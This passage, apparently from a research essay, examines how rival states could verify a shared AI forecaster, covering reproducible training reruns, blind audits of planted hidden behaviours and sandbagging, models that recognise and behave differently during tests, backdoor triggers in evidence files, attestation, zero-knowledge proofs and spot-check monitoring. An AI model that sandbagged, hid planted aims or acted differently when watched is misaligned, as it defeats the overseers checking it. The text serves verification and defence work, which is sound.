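
Small arithmetic differences can change which word a model chooses. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 general-knowledge questions with no randomness in its choice of words, first one at a time on a single chip and then in groups of four on four chips. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, in a mode meant to give repeatable results, the two runs gave the same answer to 25 questions. They matched on none with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic and on all 32 with CertiSum. Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers and another to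 adjust the weights, and the two can calculate different probabilities for the same words.

The simplest remedy is for A to save every answer and its score. B could then use the answers as a fixed corpus and repeat the adjustments to the weights without generating any answers. But A could insert answers of its own, so B would have to rerun individual answers to check that the model really wrote them. The same problem arises when A uses the finished forecaster.

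The alternative is to make both programs exact. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to widely used software for running models, gives settings that make this stage repeatable bit for bit. Its example trains a model with half a billion weights on school-level mathematics problems. OPEN-1B stops before this stage, and *AViD Workshop 2026* lists assurance of training, rather than of deployed models, as a direction for future research.

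If the forecaster learns by searching the news and earning rewards for accurate forecasts, B has to repeat the run with the same search results that A used. The provenance record would then have to include every page the model retrieved during training.

### What a rerun would cost

The cost depends mostly on the model's size and on how much the exact arithmetic slows the run. The estimates below use two models, OPEN-1B and gpt-oss-120B. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, and training it took 48 H100 chips about 28 days. Training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, according to figures in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is about 1,100 times as many as for OPEN-1B. The assumed rent is $2.50 per chip per hour.

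| | OPEN-1B | A model like gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | About 4.5 × 10^21 | About 5 × 10^24 |
| Rerun at OPEN-1B's actual speed | 32,000 chip-hours, $80,000 | About 35 million chip-hours, $90 million |
| Rerun at the speed of ordinary training | About 3,100 chip-hours, $8,000 | About 3.5 million chip-hours, $9 million |

With 10,000 chips, the larger rerun would take about five months at OPEN-1B's speed and two weeks at ordinary speed. CertiSum's results suggest that the lower figure is possible, if they hold at that scale. B would repeat only the run that produced the final model, so it would also avoid the cost of A's experiments and failed attempts. Even $90 million could be worth spending if the blackout forecast is 20%, but at 2% it would use up nearly all of the treaty's $100 million value to each State.

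A forecaster as small as OPEN-1B would take little computing to check, but it would be useless. It scored 25.9% on a four-choice general-knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%. Lu and Zhang's small models also forecast badly. A shared forecaster has to be accurate enough that both governments would rather use it than argue from their own estimates, though it needn't match the best model. Nobody yet knows how small such a forecaster could be. The required size may fall because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable.

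A treaty on AI could limit the forecaster's size. Scher and colleagues propose one, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Training OPEN-1B would fall below both limits. Training a model like gpt-oss-120B would break the ban, and so would B's rerun, unless the States agreed on an exemption. Rerunning the training of a forecaster just under the ban's limit would cost roughly $2 million to $18 million, and the treaty's inspectors would already be monitoring both runs.

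## Finding hidden behaviour in a model that both sides can open

If State B reruns the agreed training recipe and gets the same hash as State A, that recipe produced these weights. But the recipe may include planted documents that B's analysts missed, and the rerun would reproduce their effect too.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why reading a program's source code cannot show that it is safe if a corrupted compiler built it. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and it has usually been translated by an earlier version of itself. Thompson altered a compiler for the Unix operating system in two ways. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that opened any account. When it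 translated a compiler, it added both alterations again. He then deleted the alterations from the source code, which now looked clean but still produced a corrupted compiler when translated with the existing one. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He tried the trick on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

Wheeler (2009), *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to check whether a compiler has been corrupted. In the simplest case, an investigator translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. The resulting program should do the same job as the suspect compiler, though its bits will differ because the second compiler makes different choices. The investigator then uses this new program to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has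 not been corrupted, the final output should match it bit for bit, because both were made from the same source by programs that do the same job. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler used for the check.

For a trained model, the corpus and training code take the place of source code, and the training software and chips take the place of the compiler. B can therefore copy Wheeler's method by repeating the run with its own software on its own chips, which would expose a corrupted training program. An AI model that grades the forecaster's answers in training is harder to check this way, and its bias could pass to later models if the forecaster graded its own successor. B could repeat the run with a second grader, but even two untampered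 graders will score some answers differently and so produce different weights, because they don't share an exact standard like the programming language definition that compilers follow.

A successful check with Wheeler's method shows that a program matches its source code, but the source may still contain what he calls "maliciously misleading code", which does damage while looking harmless. Reviewers can miss such code, as Shulman noted of open-source software, so B still has to examine the finished model.

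Testing alone cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviour. Thompson's password program worked normally until someone typed the secret password, so it would have passed ordinary tests. Cryptographers have also proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear, someone who controls a model's training can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Auditors might still catch a less careful saboteur, and experiments give some idea of how often they do.

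### Auditors who do not know what they are looking for

In a blind auditing exercise, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that sought high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and was trained further to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams identified the aim. But the exercise included no models without a planted behaviour, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported a hidden behaviour where there was none.

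In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and their partners set two teams of three or four people against each other. The first team trained five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests of ability, as a model might do to hide a dangerous skill. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could look suspicious. The second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It missed one dishonest model and accused all three honest ones, so it judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

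False accusations should worry both States. If B wrongly accused A of sabotage, the talks might collapse, and A could not clear itself by pointing to the matching hashes.

Further training was better at restoring hidden ability than at detecting it. After training on a single correct example of the task, every model that had been hiding its ability performed as well as it could. Some of the other models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training on other tasks did not bring out the hidden ability. This makes the method hard to apply to a forecaster, since B would need a correct answer to the blackout question and nobody has one. Taylor and colleagues also caution that they cannot estimate how often such audits succeed from ten models, five of them from a trial round, and one team of auditors.

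Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them test enough cases to report success rates as percentages. They built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws, which is close to what B would fear in a forecaster for treaty talks. In each run, the agent questioned a model at length and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right.

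With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity, which require access to its weights, did less well overall and made the agent slightly worse on the models that were hardest to audit. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

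The right tool could still make a great difference. On one type of model sceptical of AI regulation, an auditor using conversation alone exposed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, and one that only supplied text raised it to 15. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, and B could use a stronger model. But if an auditor submits ten guesses and only one is right, the other nine are false accusations, and B could hardly present all ten to A.

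These percentages may be too low or too high for a forecaster that A had corrupted carefully. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined planted models from two earlier collections and found that the training had often damaged them in other ways, such as making them worse at conversation. When they retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, one common tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some training methods also left traces that would make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

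A could also practise evading B's tests. Wheeler points out that an attacker can run the standard tools for finding harmful code repeatedly, revising the code until it passes. A could do the same with any tests B published, so B should keep some of them secret. This is a good reason for B to hold its own copy of the weights, because A could see which questions B asked if B tested the model in A's data centre.

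### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

An audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way under examination as in use, and language models are getting better at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 records to measure how well 12 models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than its predecessors.

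B can't assume that a model has failed to recognise a test just because its written reasoning never mentions one. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each conversation, whether it had been a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic called the rates of test awareness in its Mythos 5 model "significant, and not always verbalized".

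Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do. In one experiment, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on models with public weights, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's attempt to train models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's behaviour because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

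Researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because B holds the weights, it could try the same adjustment on the forecaster and see whether the blackout forecast changed.

### What is easier to check in a forecaster

Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI could become more transparent than people, so that rivals could demonstrate to one another that it works in a particular way. A forecaster is better suited to this kind of verification than a general assistant.

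B knows in advance which question matters, and the official forecast depends on that question and one sealed file of evidence. B therefore doesn't have to imagine every situation in which a hidden behaviour might appear, as an auditor of a general assistant does. It can run the same question and file on its own copy of the model as often as it likes. If the weights, inputs, random numbers and arithmetic are identical, the answer will be the same as in the official run, so even a model that can detect tests has no cue to distinguish the rehearsal from the official run.

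The forecaster also takes no actions in the world. If it works offline from a sealed file, a hidden behaviour can only change the probability or the explanation. Auditors of general assistants usually need another AI model to judge the outputs, but B does not need one to judge the probability, because it is a number.

Once A has committed to the weights, B could also privately test 200 rewordings of the blackout question and remove the evidence articles one at a time. If the official wording contained a trigger phrase, the forecast would jump when B removed the phrase, and A would find that hard to explain as an accident.

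Rewording a question exposes hidden behaviour only if that behaviour depends on the wording. If the model understates AI risk however B asks, the answers to all 200 versions will agree. B then needs a reference model for comparison, which it can make if the training recipe is reproducible. B can repeat the training without the documents it distrusts, or resume training without them from weights saved before the model was trained on them, and then put the same questions to both models.

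The comparison can still miss a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took a small model that can reason before it answers and trained copies of it on medical advice, a varying share of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the copies' answers to unrelated questions about their behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Readings of the model's internal activity had shown the change all along. B should therefore compare the models with reasoning on and with it off, although Kaplan tested conduct, such as whether the model accepted being shut down, and not forecasts.

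### How many questions would reveal 3% in place of 5%

A small shift is much harder to find. Suppose the model would forecast a 5% chance of a blackout without tampering, and A has lowered this to 3%. In the running example, the treaty is worth $250 million to each State at 5% and $150 million at 3%. If its limits cost A $200 million, the shift would give A grounds to refuse the treaty.

B could wait and count events, as in the earlier test of a 2% forecast. With the same test, about 580 independent questions would have to resolve before B could notice that events forecast at 3% happen 5% of the time.

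Paired questions are quicker because B doesn't have to wait for outcomes. B puts each question to both the suspect model and the reference model and records the gap between their answers. Let d be the average shift that B wants to detect and s the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how widely they scatter when nobody has tampered. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false accusation, now allowing for a shift in either direction, the number of questions is approximately

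n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 7.85 × (s/d)²

Lu and Zhang's small forecaster gives a rough value for s. Its answers differed by an average of six percentage points between two identical runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points if the gaps follow a bell curve. This is probably too high for the questions that concern B, because forecasts near 5% have less room to move. Averaging ten runs of each model cuts the standard deviation to about 2.4 points. But two honest models will also disagree somewhat because of differences in training, which rerunning them does not remove. The last two rows below assume that this disagreement brings s to 4 points.

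| Comparison | Scatter of the gaps (s) | Average shift (d) | Paired questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each model | 7.5 points | 2 points | About 110 |
| Average of ten runs of each | 2.4 points | 2 points | About a dozen |
| Ten runs, and honest models also differ | 4 points | 2 points | About 30 |
| The same, with only one question in ten shifted | 4 points | 0.2 points | About 3,100 |

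B could write 30 distinct questions about AI agents and power grids by varying the region, the length of the blackout and the deadline. But if A had shifted only a tenth of the questions in B's test, the other nine-tenths would dilute the effect, and B would need a hundred times as many questions. In Kaplan's data, harmful training strongly changed some kinds of behaviour, but a single score across all his questions would have missed this in the same way. B should therefore score each subject separately.

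Rewordings do not count as extra questions. Kaplan wrote six versions of most of his questions and treated each set of six as one, because answers to different versions tend to move together. With two hundred versions of the blackout question, B could establish very precisely that the suspect model forecasts 3% and the reference model 5%, but not whether A had planted the gap, since clean models could differ by that much on a single question. To see how large a gap appears by chance, Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model. B could extend this by training several clean models with different random seeds and measuring how far apart their forecasts fall, though each model would need its own training run.

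With s at 4 points, B could reliably detect a gap on the blackout question alone only if the gap was about 11 points or more. B would catch a forecast cut from 20% to 2%. But in the original example, where A signs only above 10%, B would miss a cut from 12% to 8%, which is enough to change A's decision. B would need about ten related questions to catch that cut, and would catch it only if A had shifted all of them.

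## Proving which model gave the forecast and what it was shown

Even if State B inspects a model and finds nothing wrong with it, State A could use a different model for the official forecast. B needs evidence that the inspected model produced the forecast and that nobody chose the model's inputs to suit A.

Companies need similar evidence, for instance to show that nobody has tampered with a model they sell. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can check claims about AI systems, attended by more than 100 researchers. It describes proving which version of a model is running as commercially useful and feasible with current methods. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's answers so that others can trace them to particular weights. Researchers at the workshop discussed four approaches that B could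 use: recomputing the answer, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and physical measurement.

### One forecast from question to signed answer

*EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on verifiable AI answers, treats an answer as a function of the model, the type of chip, the prompt, the random seed and the settings for choosing words. If the States fix all five, they should get the same answer every time. A forecasting system that reads documents and combines several runs needs a record of more than these five.

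| Step | What the States record | What A could do without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | Hash of the weights, in the number format the model runs in | Use other weights, or a cruder copy of the right ones |
| Write the prompt | Every word the model receives, including standing instructions | Add an instruction to distrust high estimates |
| Supply the evidence | Hash and position of each document, and the search that found it | Leave out documents, or add some |
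| Choose words | Random seed, and how much randomness the model may use | Try many seeds and report the run it likes best |
| Do the arithmetic | Chip type, number of chips, software versions and how many requests the chips processed together | Blame a changed answer on rounding |
| Combine the runs | Number of runs and the rule that turns them into one probability | Drop the runs it dislikes |
| Publish | Full text of every run, the final probability and the time, signed by both States | Replace the forecast later |

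The States should draw the seeds jointly too, after they have fixed everything else, and publish the average of many runs. Otherwise A could try many seeds and report the run that suits it best. Identical runs of Lu and Zhang's small forecaster differ by six points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about five points for a single run if its answers follow a bell curve. Suppose the average answer to the blackout question is 20% and A tries 100 seeds. The lowest run would typically be near 7%, below the 10% at which A should sign the treaty. If A reported that run with its seed, B would get the same answer when it checked, so the check would not reveal that A had picked the seed.

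### Recomputing the answer

If B has a copy of the weights, it can run the recorded prompt itself and compare the answers. The answers often differ even when nobody has cheated. A server processes several users' requests together, and a chip splits its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling, so rounding can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

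In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the chip is handling. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced the server's throughput (the amount of text it produces in a given time) by about 61.5%, and developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. The loss can be larger on the biggest models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in *CoRun*. Their method processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests while the model writes so that the chip always handles the same number. This made the server 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order routines did.

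A setting labelled "deterministic" may still give different results when a run is repeated. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic only if the same model, set-up, prompt and starting random state always produce scores for every possible next word that match bit for bit, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models. With one small model, most of the configurations matched throughout. With another, all four produced mismatches in every type of test, including when the server handled a long prompt in pieces or reused earlier work. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They note that a deterministic system can still be wrong, since it could make the same mistake every time.

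A shared forecaster answers few questions, so lost throughput hardly matters. The States could run one request at a time on a dedicated machine. In *BlockLock* (2026), repeated runs of single requests matched completely on each of the three hardware platforms tested, but this doesn't mean that runs on different platforms would match each other. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes of chip, software version or number format, so it would not cover A and B running the model on different chips.

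B could get around this with the methods for repeating a training run on other chips, such as exact sums or imitating A's chips in software. These are much more practical here because one forecast takes far less arithmetic than training. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the operator need only log the details in the arithmetic row of the table, along with the weights and how it divided the model among the chips. He has built a proof-of-concept emulator, which he has not tuned for speed, that reproduces the rounding for a model of four billion weights.

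Karvonen and colleagues instead tolerate small differences. B runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. At each position, B checks which token its copy would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens match when both sides are honest, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three candidates. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separates the right model from a copy with weights rounded to four bits. The operator does no extra work for the check.

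That tolerance is a weakness for a forecast. In a 2,000-token answer, up to 40 tokens could differ without raising suspicion, and A could choose the candidate token it preferred at each of those points, possibly including a digit of the probability. A and B should therefore require an exact match for the official forecast.

B should also be wary of methods that compare only the model's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these methods show that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A could write the forecast itself, run it through the approved model and hand over a genuine record of the resulting activity.

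### Attestation by secure chips

Attestation is useful when government A will not give government B the model's weights. A chip loads the software and model into a protected area, computes their hash and signs it with a secret key. B checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the model it inspected. The signed statement must also include the hashes of the prompt and the answer. Otherwise it proves only that the right model was loaded, and A could have taken the forecast from elsewhere.

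Modern processors and some AI chips already offer this. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme document from a British research-funding agency, describes secure hardware as practical now, though its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptographic proofs, which are still impractical for many uses. It recommends secure hardware for lower-stakes interactions or as one of several layers of protection. The workshop account reports that current systems are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights need several terabytes of memory. A forecaster with 120 billion weights would need about 0.24 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so size may not rule it out.

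Attestation is vulnerable here because it depends on a secret signing key inside the chip, and A would have the chip in its own building for as long as it liked. Existing designs offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. If A extracted the key, it could sign statements about software that never ran, and B would see a valid signature.

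The problem is worse if A's companies also designed the chips, because A's government might then obtain the key or a hidden flaw from the manufacturer without attacking anything. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. B couldn't settle the matter by examining the chip. A survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch such a flaw once the chip is in use. Arms-control inspectors have long faced the same problem with electronic instruments.

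Attestation would be more trustworthy if the machine were kept in a third country under joint guard, where A could not easily tamper with it. The States could also require matching signatures from chips that companies in A and B had designed separately, so that neither government could forge the result alone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof would let B check the computation without trusting A's chips or seeing the weights. A first publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and generates a proof that those weights, given the prompt, produced the answer. B checks the proof on its own computer. Current systems usually still have to reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

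Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. Checking it is quick.

| System and model | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | About 44 minutes for one token | – |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | 6.5 minutes for the inference run tested | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights | 13 minutes for one pass, plus 16 minutes for the commitment | – |
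| NanoZK, a 12-layer model | – | About 0.02 seconds |

The first and third rows come from Karvonen and colleagues, and the second comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer its own proof, so many machines can work on the proofs at once.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, and call the technique impractical for commercial services. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but a model can also process a finished answer in one pass, and Cankaya reports that the 13-minute proof covered 2,048 tokens on a single chip. At that rate, proving a forecast that involved reading and writing 100,000 tokens would take about 11 hours, or somewhat longer because some of the work grows faster than the text. Negotiators could wait that long, even though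 a chatbot's customers would not.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. These examples have at most 13 billion weights, and a useful forecaster may need many more. At the May workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described progress that makes real-time proofs for the best models increasingly plausible in the coming years, but the States could not count on having them for talks in 2027.

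The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips round as they go, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one A ran. *IMMACULATE* (2026) handles this by proving that a run stayed within a permitted distance of the committed model, which again leaves A some room to steer the answer. More simply, A and B could agree that the official forecast is whatever the whole-number version produces. In tests that Cankaya cites, rounding a model this way barely affected how well it predicted text, but nobody has tested the effect on forecasts.

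Methods that need much less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* records a model's internal activity, which takes about six milliseconds, then shows the checker a sampled path through it, which takes about 12 milliseconds to check. This reveals some of the weights to the checker. Because the check covers only part of the calculation, it is better at catching the replacement of a whole model than a small change to one.

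### Measuring the machines from outside

Physical measurement does not require the chip to report anything. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a current-sensing coil on the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on these traces distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also recorded 680 traces in which the operator had disguised training as inference.

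The method doesn't slow the chip, and a power reading reveals little about A's secrets. The workshop account describes this coarseness as an advantage between rival countries. But an altered copy of the forecaster would do the same operations on slightly different numbers, so its power use would probably look the same to B. B could use the sensor to check that A's machine was running inference when A said it was, and was not training anything. It would need another method to identify the model.

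### The Glass Perimeter

The design in Cankaya's working paper combines recomputation with control of everything that enters or leaves the machines. It is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' equipment connects only through optical fibre. It is meant for AI treaties between countries that would not trust any chip the other had made. One country's customers and engineers could keep using its data centre while the other country checked what the data centre had done.

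An optical splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together, so that light travelling down one also enters the other. It has no electronics, and both States can inspect it for tampering. The States would put splitters on the cables that connect the monitored machines to the outside world, and the rest would work as follows:

1. B's device receives a copy of all the traffic, computes hashes of it and sends out only the hashes.
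2. Another splitter shows A exactly what B's device has sent. A computes the same hashes itself, so it knows that B is not smuggling out secrets.
3. A stores the traffic, along with a list of what each part of it was.
4. B later picks some of the hashes at random. A delivers the matching traffic, and whatever is needed to repeat the work, to a sealed room inside its own building.
5. Computers belonging to A, B and a third party each repeat the calculation. If they agree, only the verdict leaves the room.

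The heavy arithmetic in the sealed room needs fast AI chips, which B may not be able to make. Cankaya would let B use an untrusted chip but keep A's claimed answer hidden from it, so that a corrupted chip could not simply return that answer. A small computer of B's own would then compare the chip's result with A's claim.

The sealed room contains the weights, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. B's computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a mismatch, so the States would have to agree how many mismatches to tolerate. They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from cheating or a technical fault. Otherwise A could pass off cheating as a malfunction, or B could wreck the treaty over a harmless bug.

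Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a draft. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* raises unresolved questions about splitting very fast optical signals and calls for a first demonstration limited to inference.

In the online exchange *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, one reader objected that the design fails if A has data centres that B doesn't know about. Cankaya replied that this is an important problem but outside the paper's scope. Hidden data centres would seriously weaken a ban on large training runs, but they matter much less for a shared forecaster. B only needs to know how A produced the official answer, and A's private forecasts elsewhere don't change that.

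### Why spot checks suit bulk traffic better than forecasts

B would check only a sample of the traffic in the Glass Perimeter, and a simple rule determines how much it learns. Suppose a share p of A's answers are "dirty", meaning that they break the agreement, and B checks n answers at random. The chance that every one is clean is (1 − p)^n. If B finds no dirty answers, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately

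p < 3/n

After 300 clean checks, B can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers are dirty, and after 3,000, less than 0.1%. The total number of answers makes no difference, so the rule works for a data centre that handles billions of requests. It also suits catching the cheating that such treaties aim to prevent, because secretly training a model or running a banned service takes many violations. Cankaya notes that a State trying to stay hidden fails if it is caught even once.

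With the forecaster, A might need to cheat only once. Suppose the system answers 2,000 questions during the talks and A alters one of them. The altered share is 0.05%, far below the share that 300 clean checks can rule out.

| Answers checked, all clean | Share of dirty answers that B can rule out in bulk traffic | Chance of catching one altered forecast among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 5% |
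| 300 | Above 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 50% |
| 1,900 | Above 0.16% | 95% |
| 2,000 | Above 0.15% | 100% |

B would always check the blackout forecast. A could instead alter a less obvious one, such as the chance that AI agents will escape a test environment this year, and use it to argue that B's fears are exaggerated.

The 2,000 forecasts are few enough to recompute in full. If each took an hour on a machine with eight chips, recomputing them all would take 16,000 chip-hours and cost $40,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, far less than retraining a model like gpt-oss-120B. B could then check that every answer matches exactly instead of relying on a confidence level.

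The States could go further and drop traffic monitoring. They could run the forecaster in the sealed room from the start, give all three computers the same input, and publish a forecast only if the three results matched. A would not have to expose the rest of its data centre, and B would check every forecast before it became official.

### What the model was shown

A matching recomputation would show that the inspected model gave the answer, but the prompt might have contained a false article, like those that Zhang and Stadie planted, or a one-sided selection of true ones. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't detect either problem, because they don't check whether the prompt's contents are true or balanced.

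The States could deal with this by compiling the evidence together. They would agree on the search terms and sources before anyone knew the results. At a set time, both would run the searches from their own networks and save every page. A government can make its websites show different pages to foreign and domestic visitors, but comparing the hashes of the two States' copies would reveal this. The States would then merge their collections. Each could add a fixed number of documents, say 20, and attach a short reply to any of the other's documents, but neither could remove any. They would put the documents in random order, in case the model gives more weight to what it reads first, and both would sign the hash of the finished file.

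Some forecasters search while they work, so nobody can compile the file beforehand. The log then has to include every search and every page returned. Recomputation shows that the model asked for those searches, but B still needs evidence of what the network returned. The device described in Cankaya and colleagues' paper could supply that evidence. It sits on every cable into the data centre, hashes everything that enters or leaves, and uses splitters so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. With the device in place, A could not later claim that the model had seen a different page, but A could still have fed it a false page at the time, so B should fetch the pages itself.

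The evidence file could also trigger a backdoor. If A had planted one that responds to an unusual phrase, it could put the phrase in one of its 20 documents, leaving nothing suspicious in the official question. Cankaya and colleagues face a related problem, since people can hide messages in ordinary text sent to a model. They suggest that a device could rewrite such text while keeping its meaning, but caution that this might make the answers worse. A and B could have a separate model paraphrase every document and then run the forecast on both versions. If the two forecasts differed widely, B would know to examine the documents.

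To see how much the evidence matters, the States could ask for three forecasts, one from A's documents alone, one from B's alone and one from the whole file. Suppose the results are 4%, 22% and 12%. The whole file supports a treaty, since A should sign above 10%, but the result would depend on whose documents the model reads. The States could then remove B's documents one at a time to find the few that raise the forecast most, and argue about those. If all three forecasts fell between 11% and 13%, they could stop arguing about the evidence.

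### Asking questions in private

Each State will also want to ask questions that it would not show the other. B might want to know how likely an attack on a particular substation would be to spread, and A would learn from the question alone where B felt weak. B can ask such questions on its own premises if it has a copy of the weights, but it has to send them to A's building if only A has the weights.

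At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, described a similar arrangement for testing AI models. The auditor tests the developer's model without receiving it or handing over the tests, which may contain classified material. A and B could do the same in the sealed room. B would send in an encrypted question, which the computers inside would decrypt. A's computer would have access to the decrypted question, but the room's controls would stop it from passing anything to A. The answer would leave in a form only B could read.

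A would worry that B might extract the weights through the answers. Limiting each answer to a whole percentage from 0 to 100 would prevent this, because such an answer carries less than seven bits. A model with 120 billion weights stored at four bits each contains 480 billion bits, so B would need about 70 billion answers to copy it. But B would then not see the model's reasons. A few sentences of explanation would carry far more information than the number, so the States would have to agree on how many words to allow.

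If B wanted to use a private answer in the talks, it would need to prove that the forecaster gave it. The room could publish a hash of each question and answer, adding a random string before hashing so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. B could then reveal one pair and let A check it against the published hash. But B could have asked the question in 50 different ways and revealed only the highest answer. A would see 50 hashes and could not tell whether the other 49 concerned the same subject. The States could require anyone who cites a private answer to reveal every question from the same session, which would discourage B from mixing sensitive questions with ones it hoped to use.

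## Comparing separately built forecasters instead of sharing one

Every check described so far requires State A to give State B access to its training data, its weights or a sealed room in its data centre. The States could avoid this if each built its own forecaster, trained it to be as accurate as possible, and compared its answers with the other's. They would exchange only questions, forecasts and perhaps reasons. B would not need to trust A's model because it could rely on its own.

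### Why matching answers might persuade rivals

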